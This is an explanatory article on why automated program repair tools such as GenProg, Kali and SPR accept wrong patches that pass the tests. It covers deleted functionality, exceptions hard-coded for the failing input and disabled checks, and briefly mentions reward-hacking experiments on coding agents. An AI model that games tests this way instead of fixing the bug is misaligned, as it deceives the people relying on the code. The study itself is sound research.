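# Recurring forms of wrong patches that pass the tests in automated program repair

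## How a repair tool decides that a patch works

Automated program repair tools change a buggy program's code to try to remove the bug. Users supply the program and, in most cases, a test suite, which is a set of inputs and checks used to decide whether the program behaves as required. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the tool searches for a patch, a code change that makes every test pass. In *Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury (2019) state the problem roughly as follows: given a program that fails one or more tests in a suite, find a small modification of the program that passes the suite. This statement mentions the tests but not the bug itself.

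People who read the patches that repair tools accept keep finding wrong ones, which fall into a few recurring kinds. Many of the known cases come from GenProg, a repair tool for C programs introduced in 2009 by researchers at the universities of Virginia and New Mexico. Two GenProg stories, one about a sorting program that returns an empty list and the other about a deleted file of expected outputs, have spread well beyond software engineering. Relying on tests was controversial when GenProg appeared, its developers recall in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), but it remains the de facto standard in the field. Coding agents, which use language models to edit whole software projects, also rely on tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), they face the same problem of evidence in a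 larger setting.

### An upload function with the wrong limit

Suppose a website has a function that decides whether to take a file, where n is the size of the file in whole megabytes. The function should accept anything up to 100, but the programmer typed 10:

```
answer = "accept"
if n > 10:
    answer = "reject"
return answer
```

The test suite has two tests.

| Test input | Required answer | Buggy function | With 10 changed to 100 |
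|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5 | accept | accept (passes) | accept (passes) |
| n = 50 | accept | reject (fails) | accept (passes) |

The correct patch changes 10 to 100. The function then accepts files of 11 to 100 megabytes as well as smaller ones, and still rejects a file of 101 megabytes. No test checks that rejection, because the largest n in the suite is 50 and neither test requires the function to reject anything.

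Two tests is close to the number used in some published experiments. *GenProg*, the 2012 journal paper by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues that describes the tool in detail, reports experiments in which each program came with one failing test and roughly two to six passing ones.

### How GenProg searches

GenProg is a generate-and-validate repair tool, meaning that it produces many candidate patches and accepts one that passes the test suite. It produces them by genetic programming, a search method that keeps a population of program variants, changes them at random and creates new variants from those that score best.

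The search starts with a guess at where the bug sits. GenProg runs the tests on the buggy program and records which statements each test executes. A statement that only the failing test reaches gets a weight of 1.0. A statement that both the failing test and some passing test reach gets a much smaller weight, 0.01 in one of the two standard settings and 0 in the other. Statements that the failing test never reaches get 0, and GenProg leaves them alone. In the upload function, the line `answer = "reject"` runs only for n = 50, so it carries the full weight. The line that contains the actual mistake runs in both tests and gets 0.01 at most. The search therefore concentrates on the act of rejecting and hardly touches the number that triggers it. (The strong bias did not hold up well. Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer (2013), in *Current challenges in automatic software repair*, report that on their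 largest set of bugs it was better to weight all these statements equally, or to favour those that both kinds of test execute.)

GenProg then picks one of three operations for a chosen statement, with equal probability: delete it, insert a copy of another statement after it, or swap it with another statement. A later version dropped the swap and instead replaced the statement with a copy of another. In both versions, all the inserted code comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program that does something wrong in one place often does it correctly in another. GenProg never edits inside an expression.

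In the upload function, changing 10 to 100 is an edit inside an expression, so GenProg could reach the correct behaviour only if another part of the program already contained a suitable statement with the right limit. Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury make the same point with a function that classifies triangles. Its repair needs the comparison `a == c`, which occurs nowhere in the program, so a tool that only copies existing conditions cannot build it. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, note that SPR, a later repair tool with a richer set of edits, has correct patches within its reach for 20 of the 105 bugs from real programs in GenProg's main benchmark, and that only 3 of those patches are within GenProg's reach.

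Next, GenProg compiles each variant and runs it on the tests. A variant that does not compile scores zero. Every other variant gets a fitness score:

fitness(P) = W₊ × (number of initially passing tests that P passes) + W₋ × (number of initially failing tests that P passes)

The journal paper sets W₊ to 1 and W₋ to 10, so that fixing the fault counts for more than preserving any single piece of existing behaviour. The sum includes the initially passing tests to penalise patches that fix the fault by removing behaviour the program needs. Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer describe a web server that an attacker can crash, and a variant whose request-handling function does nothing except return. The variant survives the attack but no longer serves pages. Only a further test that requests a page and compares the result with the correct one rules it out.

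The buggy upload function scores 1 and the correctly patched one scores 11. A variant that accepted the 50-megabyte file and rejected the 5-megabyte one would score 10, so the search would probably use it to produce further variants. The only other possible score is 0. Fast, Le Goues and colleagues (2010) identified this coarse scoring as a weakness in *Designing Better Fitness Functions for Automated Program Repair*. A program either passes a test or does not, so a half-finished repair often adds nothing to the score. Qi and colleagues add that when only one test fails, the buggy program already passes all the others, so there are no gradual improvements in score to guide the search, and a genetic search can easily become a random one.

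GenProg discards the variants that score zero, favours the high scorers among the rest, exchanges parts between pairs of them, mutates them again and repeats. The population in the journal paper was 40 and the limit was 10 generations. The search stops at the first variant that passes every test. That variant typically carries at least ten times as many changes as it needs, so a clean-up step removes each edit that makes no difference to the test results. This makes the patch short enough to read (5.1 lines on average), but because the clean-up relies on the same tests as the search, it would also remove an edit that protected only untested inputs.

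The tool's algorithm can detect only whether a candidate patch passes all the tests. The journal paper is explicit about this, and says that the test cases "define patch correctness". A web page about the tool, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, says instead that the process ends when a candidate "retains all required functionality and fixes the bug".

### Plausible patches and correct patches

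Two words keep these things apart. A *plausible* patch is one whose program gives the correct output on every input in the test suite. A *correct* patch removes the bug and keeps the program's intended behaviour on all inputs, tested or not. Qi and colleagues used the distinction to go back over published results. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, had reported in 2012 that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. When Qi and colleagues applied the patches again and compared the outputs with the right ones, 18 of the bugs had a plausible patch and 2 had a correct one. (Most of the plausible patches simply deleted code.)

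The fall from 55 to 18 came from testing machinery that recorded a pass when the output was wrong, while the fall from 18 to 2 came from test suites that did not test enough. The strict meaning of "plausible" is useful because it separates these two causes. Usage varies, though, and Wu and colleagues apply the word to any patch that a given suite accepts, regardless of what the suite checks.

Current work still reports both the number of plausible patches, which pass the tests, and the number of correct ones. *BRIEF* (2026) describes a method that gives a language-model repair tool a plan before it writes the patch. In its best configuration with RepairAgent, one such tool, the method produced 336 plausible patches on a collection of real Java bugs. Of these, 256 were correct, so nearly a quarter were wrong.

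Correctness is harder to establish, because somebody has to decide what the program should do. The usual procedure, also followed in *BRIEF*, is to compare the patch with the one the program's own developers wrote and inspect any differences by hand. Requiring identical code would be too strict. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct differed in code from the developers' version. GenProg's developers applied a looser standard in 2012, and in their retrospective they still think that strict comparison with the program developers' fix is likely too restrictive. For the upload function, the intended behavior is clear, since the limit should be 100.

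### What a finite test suite can settle

Write f(x) for the patched program's output on input x, and f\*(x) for the output it ought to give. A test, in the definition that Fast and colleagues use, consists of an input and a comparator, the function that decides whether the program's response counts as right. Let a suite have inputs x₁ to xₖ with comparators c₁ to cₖ. Then a patch is

- *accepted* if cᵢ(f(xᵢ)) = pass for every i from 1 to k;
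- *plausible* if f(xᵢ) = f\*(xᵢ) for every i from 1 to k;
- *correct* if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x that the program may receive.

Where several outputs would be right, the equals sign means "is one of the right outputs". A generate-and-validate tool can evaluate only the condition for acceptance.

Take the step from plausible to correct. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, write each test as a constraint of the form x = I → f(I) = O: if the input is I, the output must be O. For any other input the condition is false, so the constraint holds no matter what the program does. The whole upload suite amounts to

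(n = 5 → accept) ∧ (n = 50 → accept)

and every other n is free. The general result needs no more than this. Take a correct program, change its output on one untested input, and the result passes the same tests and is wrong. As long as any input lies outside the suite, such a program exists, and GenProg's developers concede as much in their retrospective. More tests do help. If the candidates stay the same and the tests always give the same verdicts, then adding tests can only keep or shrink the set of accepted patches, as Wu and colleagues point out. But a finite suite on an unbounded range of inputs never shrinks that set to the correct patches alone.

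Whether an accepted patch is also plausible depends on the comparator. If cᵢ passes several different outputs for the test's input, the test cannot distinguish between them. Qi and colleagues use the term *weak proxy* for an acceptance check that tests something weaker than correct output. Their main example is a check that the program finished with exit code 0, which conventionally indicates success. Such a comparator would pass the upload function on n = 50 with the bug still in it. Similarly, tests that run every line of the program can still miss bugs, because a test can execute a line without checking what the line did.

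Yu and colleagues also divide the inputs by whether the buggy program handles them correctly, which shows where tests are missing. In the upload function, the buggy inputs run from 11 to 100, and all others are good inputs, which the function already handles correctly. A perfect patch repairs every buggy input and breaks no good ones. A patch that repairs only some of the buggy inputs is an incomplete fix, and one that breaks good inputs causes a regression. The suite tests one buggy input (50) and one good input (5), but none of the good inputs above 100, where the right answer is "reject".

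Wrong patches that pass the tests are common. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined 1,104 search spaces, the sets of candidate patches open to a tool, for SPR and its successor Prophet. A space typically held at most one correct patch per bug, while wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more numerous. A tool that stops at the first patch that passes will therefore usually stop at a wrong one, unless it has other information to guide it. Enlarging the space to include more correct patches sometimes led the tools to find fewer of them.

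### Four places where a wrong patch can act

The upload function and its tests contain all four. The code that does the work is the line that sets the answer to "reject". The condition on the input, `n > 10`, determines which files that line applies to. The output is `return answer`; in a larger program it would be the text that the program prints or the file that it writes. The checker is outside the function and consists of the script that calls it with 5 and 50, the stored right answers, and the comparison of the function's results with those answers.

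Changes to the work, the condition or the output all alter f. A change to the checker alters cᵢ, which the definitions above treat as fixed. This can happen only if the patched program can influence the machinery that tests it, as it could in GenProg's largest group of bugs, which were in the PHP interpreter. Qi and colleagues found that the script that ran the tests was itself a PHP program, executed by the patched interpreter.

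The division is based on where a patch takes effect. The form of the edit is a poor guide to this, because deleting a single statement can take effect in any of the four places.

A wrong patch of this kind from an early repair tool shows what selection by tests permits, and it is not evidence that the tool intended to get round the tests. GenProg receives source code and tests, and it makes its edits at random. It has no description of the task and no representation of what an upload limit is for. RSRepair makes the same kinds of edit but replaces the genetic search with plain random sampling. It reportedly finds patches faster and in fewer trials than GenProg, so there is not much of a strategy to attribute to these tools.

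A test suite that accepts a wrong patch may still be good enough for its original purpose. Qi and colleagues observe that a suite with limited coverage may serve human developers well, because they understand the program more broadly and want the patch to be right. A programmer who opened the upload function would see that it had a limit and would keep one, even without a test at n = 101.

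## Patches that delete functionality

GenProg evaluates patches only by running the tests, and it can pass both of the upload function's tests by removing the limit. If it deletes the line `answer = "reject"`, the condition above that line has no effect and the function accepts every file.

| Input | Required answer | Buggy function | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5 (tested) | accept | accept | accept |
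| n = 50 (tested) | accept | reject | accept |
| n = 500 (not tested) | reject | reject | accept |

The patched function gets the full score of 11, so the search stops. The patch corrects the output for every buggy input, from 11 to 100, but breaks it for every input above 100, which the original function handled correctly.

Qi and colleagues repeatedly found this pattern in real programs. One test exercises a bug in a feature that no other test uses. The patch deletes the code that test runs, which removes the failure and the feature together. GenProg's weights make such patches easier to find because they direct most of the search to statements that only the failing test reaches. Changing those statements cannot make a passing test fail, since no passing test runs them.

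A functionality deletion is any patch equivalent to removing code, forcing a branch, or returning or exiting early. In the upload function, changing `n > 10` to `false` has the same effect as deleting the line beneath it. Inserting an extra `return answer` just above the condition also has the same effect, even though that patch only adds code.

### How many accepted patches were deletions

It is hard to judge an edit's effect from its form alone, so Qi and colleagues read each plausible patch together with the code around it. They checked whether the patched program behaved like the original with one statement or block removed, or with one `return` or `exit` inserted. It did for 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. AE is an extension of GenProg that works through all the possible single edits and skips those it can recognise as equivalent to an earlier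 one.

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 95% only delete functionality, but the published results include patches from ten runs on each bug, and the 110 patches cover only 18 bugs. The slides for the conference talk, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015), count by bug instead. Every plausible patch only deletes functionality for 14 of the 18 bugs (78%) with GenProg, 8 of 10 with RSRepair and 22 of 27 with AE.

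The deletions had gone largely unnoticed in earlier publications, partly because they were hard to see. GenProg edits preprocessed source code, in which a short statement can expand into many lines, and its patches often combine several edits whose overall effect is a single deletion. AE compares patches automatically but detects only shallow equivalences, such as identical text or independent instructions in a different order. The paper that introduced AE was about equivalence between patches, but it did not indicate that most of its own patches were equivalent to a deletion.

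Two of the four people who made these judgements, Long and Rinard, were also building SPR and Prophet, which compete with GenProg. That is a reason to want the evidence made public, and the group did publish its analysis of each patch. For every wrong patch it examined, the group also has a test that the patch fails.

The finding also resolved a question raised in earlier work, which was why GenProg could fix bugs with simple patches when human programmers had needed complex ones. Qi and colleagues answer that the simple patches did not fix the bugs, because they either gave wrong outputs on the tests themselves or removed code that the tests barely exercised. An earlier experiment had found that people could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. This is less surprising if most of those patches only removed code.

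### What the deleted code was for

The damage depends on what the removed code did, and some of the worst cases involve safety checks.

One function in libtiff, a library for reading and writing TIFF images, multiplies the number of items in an image field by the size of each item to find out how much data to fetch. If the product is too large for its variable, it wraps round to a wrong number. To catch this, the function should divide the product by the item size and compare the result with the original count. The buggy version mixed up the quantities in the division, so the check rejected many harmless images. The developers corrected the division, but the plausible patches from GenProg and AE removed the check. Qi and colleagues report that this reopened a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff (CVE-2006-2025). A remote attacker could use the hole to run arbitrary code.

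As with the upload function and its 50-megabyte file, the test suite contained an image that the check wrongly rejected, but none that it should reject. The same thing happened with a bug in the compiler fbc. A check against writing past the end of a buffer was too strict, and the generated patches removed it, which made the overflow possible.

In other programs the patches removed an ordinary feature. The compression program gzip went into an endless loop on a specially malformed archive, and after the patch it could no longer decompress non-zero files. Two patches to the web server lighttpd and one to PHP did similar harm. The PHP bug was in `fstat`, which reports the properties of an open file. When a PHP program supplied its own code for handling a data stream, a mistake in copying the results corrupted the interpreter's memory. The patches skipped the copying or the call to the supplied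 code, so `fstat` no longer worked on such streams. The test suite checked for the crash but not for the properties `fstat` should have reported.

Patches that remove initialization code are less predictable. An uninitialized variable holds whatever is already in memory, so whether the patch passes the tests, and therefore counts as plausible, can depend on the machine that runs them. Qi and colleagues give AE's patch for the fbc bug as an example.

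The patches for a bug in the network analyser Wireshark and another in PHP removed the code that releases memory after use. The fault was in that code, so it disappeared, but the program now keeps memory that it no longer needs. This may do no harm if the program stops before it exhausts the memory, and human developers often work around difficult memory bugs in the same way. A program that runs continuously, however, can run out of memory. The patches for a further PHP bug stopped the interpreter from recording certain resources that it would later have to release. In a test that opened and closed four million network sockets, the patched interpreter ran out of memory, while the developers' version passed.

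### nullhttpd and the first GenProg patches

The best-known example, also one of the earliest, is GenProg's patch for nullhttpd, a small web server. A remote attacker could exploit a flaw in how the server handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as completed forms. In lecture slides on automated program repair, GenProg's developers present the case as a lesson in test quality. The suite had five tests, which requested pages such as `index.html`, and GenProg removed support for POST requests altogether. With a sixth test, which sent a POST request, GenProg produced a good repair.

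Their 2012 journal paper explains why GenProg deleted the code for POST requests. Only the failing test ran that code, so GenProg gave all of it full weight when choosing where to edit, and deleting it was the easiest way to pass every test. Le Goues and colleagues write that disabling POST is "not unreasonable" as a quick fix and is safer than the common practice of putting a server into read-only mode after an alarm.

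That seems right for a site that only publishes pages, but a site with a login form would stop working for anyone not already logged in.

In a longer account of their study, Qi and colleagues examined the patches for the 11 programs in the first two GenProg papers, both from 2009. Nine of the 11 patches simply deleted functionality, by removing statements or by adding a `return` or an `exit`. Nine were also wrong, though not exactly the same nine. The wrong patch for `units`, which converts between units of measurement, adds a call that clears the table of units whenever the user types an unrecognised unit. Every later conversion then fails. The two correct patches were for programs of fewer than 30 lines that the GenProg papers used as motivating examples.

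The two groups disagree about nullhttpd. Qi and colleagues list the patch that disables POST as the reported patch for the program. They describe it as equivalent to removing the comparison that recognises a POST request, so that the server answers all such requests with an error message. GenProg's developers say that patch resulted from leaving out one test, and that the full suite led to a repair that kept the feature. If the developers are right, the tally of nine deletions would presumably fall to eight.

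Several of the other early patches also cost the program something that it was meant to do:

- `flex` generates programs that split text into tokens. The patch removed a copying step, so `flex` worked with a variable that nothing had set. It then failed to parse its input and reported rules that it did not recognise.
- `atris` is a Tetris-like game that builds the name of the user's settings file in a fixed amount of space. A very long directory name could overflow that space. The patch removed the step that builds the name, and the game went on to open a file whose name was whatever the memory contained.
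- `deroff` strips formatting commands from documents. After the patch, it treated the rest of a line as part of certain commands and threw the text away.

The patch for `indent`, which reformats C source code, shows how hard even a short deletion can be to interpret. GenProg's developers reported in one of the 2009 papers that the patch removed the handling of one style of comment. When Qi and colleagues ran the patched program, it often exited after reading an opening brace and cut off the rest of the file, but they never saw it mishandle a comment. GenProg's developers had recognised that the patch removed functionality, but they apparently misjudged which functionality it was.

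### Kali, a tool that can only delete

If nearly all the plausible patches were deletions, a tool that could do nothing else ought to do about as well. Qi and colleagues built one, called Kali, to find out. For each statement it considers, Kali can make three kinds of edit:

- *Force a branch.* If the statement is a condition, replace it with `true` or `false`.
- *Return early.* Insert a `return` before the statement. In a function that returns a pointer, the inserted line returns NULL, the pointer to nothing. In one that returns an integer, Kali tries both 0 and −1.
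- *Remove the statement*, with everything inside it.

Kali ranks statements by how closely they are tied to the failure. Let r(s, i) be a counter that marks the last time statement s ran during test i, with r(s, i) = 0 if it never ran. Neg is the set of failing tests and Pos the set of passing ones. Kali computes

- a(s) = the number of tests i in Neg with r(s, i) ≠ 0
- b(s) = the number of tests i in Pos with r(s, i) = 0
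- c(s) = the sum of r(s, i) over all i in Neg

and sorts by a(s), then uses b(s) to break ties, then c(s). Statements come first if more failing tests run them, then if fewer passing tests do, and then if they run later in the failing tests. In the upload function, the failing test runs all four statements, so a(s) = 1 for each. Only `answer = "reject"` is absent from the passing test, which gives it b(s) = 1 and puts it at the top. Like GenProg's weights, this ranking favours code that the passing tests leave unprotected.

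Kali keeps the 500 highest-ranked statements and goes through them in a fixed order. It tries all the changes to conditions, then all the inserted returns, then all the removals. It runs each candidate on the failing tests first, then on the passing ones, and drops it at the first wrong output. On the upload function it would finish almost immediately. Forcing `n > 10` to `true` fails because the function then rejects the 5-megabyte file, but forcing it to `false` passes both tests.

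Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts that had let wrong outputs through in the earlier experiments, then ran Kali on GenProg's 105 bugs. For libtiff, the repaired scripts still could not compare every part of an image, so the researchers inspected the outputs by hand and rejected 7 of the 12 patches that Kali had accepted.

| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
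|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidate patches to try for each bug it patched, while the other tools' search spaces seem to have contained tens of thousands. It usually took tens of minutes and searched the whole program, whereas GenProg needed someone to name the source file containing the bug.

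Only one correct patch in this comparison depended on copying code from elsewhere in the program. AE fixed PHP's function for splitting up web addresses by copying an existing `if` statement to a second place. Kali could not have made that patch, but it found a correct one for a different PHP bug that the other tools had missed. Qi and colleagues judge the years of work on GenProg's search method harshly on these results, at least for this set of bugs. They do not recommend Kali for producing correct patches either. It correctly fixed only 3 of the 105 bugs, which is a poor result for any tool. Kali is useful as a baseline, because a repair tool that cannot beat it has not shown that it can do more than delete code.

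GenProg's developers chose the 105 bugs, so Qi and colleagues could not have picked them to suit their argument. But the results depend on the test suites that came with those bugs. Qi and colleagues say they would expect deletion to work less well where the tests cover the faulty feature better.

### Deletion patches in everyday Java projects

In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) later tried the same idea on a much larger and less selected sample, using jKali, a Java version of Kali. The sample came from continuous integration, the practice of automatically building and testing a project after each change. They began with 14,132 failed builds of open-source projects and kept those in which exactly one test failed and they could reproduce that result. This left 1,918 builds from 674 projects.

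jKali found a patch that passed all the tests for 52 of them, or 2.7%. On GenProg's bugs, Kali had managed 27 out of 105, or 26%. Ginelli and colleagues think that the earlier sets of bugs were small and that their makers had selected the bugs in ways that favoured deletion. Their own rate is close to the 3.0% that jKali had reached on another collection drawn from failed builds. So the high rates from the GenProg studies describe what happens when a tool does find a patch on those bugs, and they are no guide to how often deletion would succeed on a typical failing build.

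For each of the 52 builds, the researchers worked out why the deletion had passed.

| Why the deletion passed | Builds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 2 | Same behaviour as the developers' fix |
| Weak test suite | 24 | No test checks the behaviour that the patch removed |
| Buggy test | 9 | The failing test itself is wrong |
| Rottening test | 6 | The patch stops the failing check from running |
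| Flaky test | 11 | The test passes or fails by chance |

The weak test suites fit Qi and colleagues' earlier explanation. In one project, a test sent a request to a web server and checked only the status code of the reply. jKali deleted the line that attached the headers to the request. The reply had the expected status code, and no test checked for the headers.

When the test is buggy, the program may have been correct. In one build, a developer had changed a program to trim the output of a command but had forgotten to update the test. jKali removed the trimming, so the outdated test passed. Another test compared a report with an expected report that contained a wrong speed. The patch deleted the line `return false` from the method that compares reports, so any two reports counted as equal. The developers instead corrected the speed in the test.

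A rottening test contains a check that runs only under some condition. One such test checked the value of a data object's "priority" property only if the object had that property. The check crashed. jKali deleted the line that gave the object its priority, so the condition became false and the test passed without checking anything. As with the removed features in gzip and PHP, the patch removed what was being tested. But this suite did contain a check on the property, and the patch disabled it by changing only the program.

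A flaky test can pass for reasons unrelated to the patch. In one case, jKali altered code that the failing test never executed. The test depended on a time limit and happened to pass on the next run. Ginelli and colleagues point out that running the failing test several times before accepting a patch would catch many such cases.

Of the 50 wrong patches, 26 passed because of a fault in a test, and 24 because the suite lacked a check. That shifts some of the blame. The usual account of functionality deletion concerns missing tests, and more tests would indeed have stopped about half of these patches. The other half needed somebody to repair a test that already existed. The developers' own fixes agree with this, since in 19 of the 52 builds they changed the tests or the test data and left the program alone. (For another 19 builds, the researchers found no relevant change or could not isolate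 one.)

The researchers assigned the categories by hand and judged correctness against the developers' fix, so individual cases are open to argument. But the examples are specific enough to check, and where the researchers blamed a weak test suite, they confirmed this by showing that an added check or test would reject the patch.

### When deletion is the right fix, or good enough

Sometimes the developers want to remove the code. GenProg correctly patched two of the 105 bugs, and in both cases the developers had also deleted code. The Python "bug" was a working feature that guessed the century of a two-digit year. The developers had decided to drop it, and the failing test reflected their decision. The PHP developers deleted an obsolete check from a function that compares parts of strings. Qi and colleagues count 36 of the 105 bugs as deliberate changes of this sort, where nothing was wrong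 with the original program. Kali's third correct patch forced a condition to `true` in code that joins two pieces of output. The developers instead rewrote the other branch, but the two versions behave identically.

Programmers also fix failures by deleting code. In the Java study, developers fixed 6 of the 52 builds just by removing an assignment, an annotation or a whole recent change. jKali found a correct patch for only two of the 52 builds, so in at least four of those six it removed something not equivalent to what the developers removed. Even when deletion is the right kind of fix, the tests may not be enough to show which code to delete.

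A wrong deletion may still help a programmer find the bug, as Qi and colleagues emphasize. By their classification, 13 of Kali's 24 wrong patches changed a line that the developers also changed, and another 5 changed the same function. A further 5 changed code connected with the developers' fix in some other way, for instance because both affected the same value. Only one, in a configuration parser, gave no useful information. When removing a piece of code makes the failure go away, a programmer learns something about the cause, and a patch that deletes one statement is easier to read than one that does the same thing through several edits.

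The Java evidence that these patches show where the bug is is weaker. Ginelli and colleagues looked at 14 cases in which the developers had fixed the program rather than a test, and the deletion overlapped with the developers' change in only 4. They advise against using such patches to find the exact line to change, but think the patches are useful for understanding a failure and especially for exposing problems in the test suite, since all 50 wrong patches revealed some weakness in it.

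Wrong patches may also mislead developers. Le Goues and colleagues' retrospective cites a 2024 experiment in which correct patches from repair tools greatly improved developers' odds of debugging a program successfully, compared with having only the tests. Patches that merely fitted the tests lowered the odds, though by less than correct patches raised them. This result covers wrong patches in general. A patch labelled as a deletion and offered as a clue might do better than one offered as a repair, but their description of the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

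In the same retrospective, the GenProg developers respond more broadly to the criticism of deletion. They argue that the quality of a patch depends on its use, without denying that their tool removed functionality. To show how comparison with a human-written fix can mislead, they describe a patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server. An attacker could crash the server with a request containing a very large tag, a number that identifies the type of request. GenProg removed the loop that handled large tags, which limited tags to values up to 127. OpenLDAP's developers kept the loop and removed some unnecessary assertions from it. The two versions behave the same in practice because OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags.

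This is a good objection to treating every deletion as an error, and Qi and colleagues would probably accept some of it. They note that one lighttpd bug made the server shut down when it met an unknown configuration setting, and that the patches at least let it start by removing the check. They compare this to the standard practice of switching off assertions in released software. But the OpenLDAP patch is harmless because of the number of tags in OpenLDAP, which someone had to look up. That number appears in no test, and GenProg had no access to it.

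The developers' main evidence that users may not notice a deletion comes from an experiment in the 2012 paper. They imagined a web server that detects an attack, pauses, obtains a patch from GenProg and resumes without supervision. The attack exploited `str_replace`, a PHP function that substitutes one piece of text for another. GenProg's patch fixed the vulnerability but disabled the replacement of single characters. To measure the effect, Le Goues and colleagues replayed 12,375 requests received by a university department's room-booking system on one day in November 2008. They counted a request as successful only if the reply matched the correct one bit for bit and arrived in time. The number of requests lost because of the damaged function was not statistically different from zero.

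The booking system called `str_replace` in 28 places. Eleven of those calls replaced longer pieces of text and still worked. Many of the others were on paths that the program rarely took, or replaced characters that seldom occurred, such as underscores in a form label. A few protected the database by altering characters that an attacker could use to tamper with it. Those calls stopped working, and the system remained safe only because it also passed its data through a second function written for that purpose. In another application on the same server that relied on `str_replace` alone, the patch would have fixed one vulnerability and introduced another.

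The retrospective concludes from this experiment that deleting functionality may be acceptable when a vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available, and that removing rarely used code can sometimes improve security. The experiment supports this for that application and that day's traffic, but not for deletions in general, because safety checks are also code that programs rarely need. For example, the libtiff patches removed a path that ordinary images never take but that blocked attacks.

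## Patches that make an exception for the failing test input

GenProg cannot write a new comparison, which is one reason why so many of its patches delete code. A tool that can build its own conditions has another way to pass the upload function's tests. It can keep the limit and exempt the file that the failing test uses:

```
answer = "accept"
if n > 10 and n != 50:
    answer = "reject"
return answer
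```

| Input | Required answer | Buggy function | After the deletion | After the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5 (tested) | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| n = 50 (tested) | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| n = 60 (not tested) | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| n = 500 (not tested) | reject | reject | accept | reject |

Unlike the deletion, the exception is an incomplete fix without a regression. It repairs only one of the 90 buggy sizes but breaks nothing that worked. A 60-megabyte file would still trigger the bug. Special-casing is the general term for a patch that changes behaviour only for the tested input, or for inputs chosen to match it.

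### An exception for every test

Such a patch exists for almost any test suite, and nobody has to understand the bug to write it. Suppose the tests require the outputs y₁ to yₖ for the inputs x₁ to xₖ, and let f be the buggy program. Define

g(x) = yᵢ if x = xᵢ for some i, and g(x) = f(x) otherwise.

In code, g is a chain of equality tests in front of the old program:

```
if x == x1: return y1
if x == x2: return y2
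...
return f(x)
```

The patched program gives the required answer on every test and behaves like the buggy one on every other input. The patch is therefore plausible, but it is wrong if the bug affects even one untested input. The chain needs a comparison only for each test that the buggy program fails, so a single failing test requires only one comparison. Some repair tools prefer small patches, but that preference does not exclude such a patch.

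In their 2019 overview, Le Goues and colleagues give a chain of this kind for the function that classifies triangles. It returns "invalid" if all three sides are −1, "equilateral" if all three are 1, and so on through the test suite. They call the example deliberately extreme and point out that the result would pass no test outside the suite. If the chain's last line were the old function, as in g, it would do no worse than the buggy program.

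A chain of equality checks on the input cannot pass a suite that requires two different outputs for the same input. Some experiments on coding agents deliberately use such contradictory tests so that no honest program can pass them all. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes test files of this kind. The tricks it checks for include code that inspects its caller to determine what to return.

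### How a tool arrives at the exception

Repair tools can produce these exceptions without being instructed to copy test data. They usually do so through condition synthesis, which works out when a branch should run and then looks for an expression that is true at exactly those times. Long and Rinard describe in *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis* how SPR does this. The method has three steps when worked through by hand on the upload function.

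1. *Find the branch values that would make each test pass.* SPR changes the condition to `n > 10 and not c`, where c is a placeholder. If c is false, the function behaves as before. If c is true, the function accepts the 50-megabyte file, so the failing test needs c to be true. For tests that already pass, SPR keeps c false.
2. *Collect the variable values at that point.* SPR runs the tests again and records the variables each time the program evaluates c. The failing test gives n = 50. The passing test gives nothing, because `n > 10` is already false for n = 5 and the program never gets as far as c.
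3. *Search for an expression that reproduces the record.* SPR's new conditions compare a variable with a value that it had during these runs, either as an equality or as the negation of one. It also tries conditions that already exist nearby in the code. It ranks the candidates by how many recorded values of c they reproduce, and runs the test suite on the best 20.

The record for the upload function has a single line, in which n is 50 and c is true. The expression `n == 50` reproduces that line, and replacing c with it gives `n > 10 and not (n == 50)`, the exception above. The number 50 appears in the program only because n had that value when the failing test ran.

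The existing condition `n > 10` also reproduces the record. Substituting it for c gives a condition that is never true, so the function accepts everything, as it did after the deletion. Condition synthesis can thus produce the same form of patch as GenProg, and Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury found in *Angelix* that many of SPR's plausible patches still delete functionality. SPR cannot generate the correct condition, `n > 100`, because its new conditions contain no "greater than" or "less than".

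The same steps can also produce a correct patch. In one PHP bug, the interpreter crashed when a program created a `DatePeriod` object, which represents a series of dates, from an empty string. The code distinguished two kinds of call by checking whether a string had nonzero length, and the empty string failed that check. SPR loosened the condition with a placeholder and found that the failing test passed if the placeholder's last value was true. It then compared the recorded variables and found that the pointer to the string was never 0 in the failing test and always 0 in the passing tests whenever the program evaluated the placeholder. SPR added the condition `isostr != 0`, which has the same effect as the developers' fix.

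That condition is also a comparison with a value from the test runs, just like `n == 50`. But in this program a pointer value of 0 means that there is no text, which is the distinction the code needed, whereas 50 means nothing in particular to the upload function. There were also 6,974 passing tests to guard against a bad guess. Over the 69 genuine defects in GenProg's benchmark, SPR found a plausible patch for 38, and for 11 of those the first one it found was correct. (SPR makes other kinds of edit as well, so the 27 failures are not all wrong conditions.)

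### Why the tests leave so many conditions

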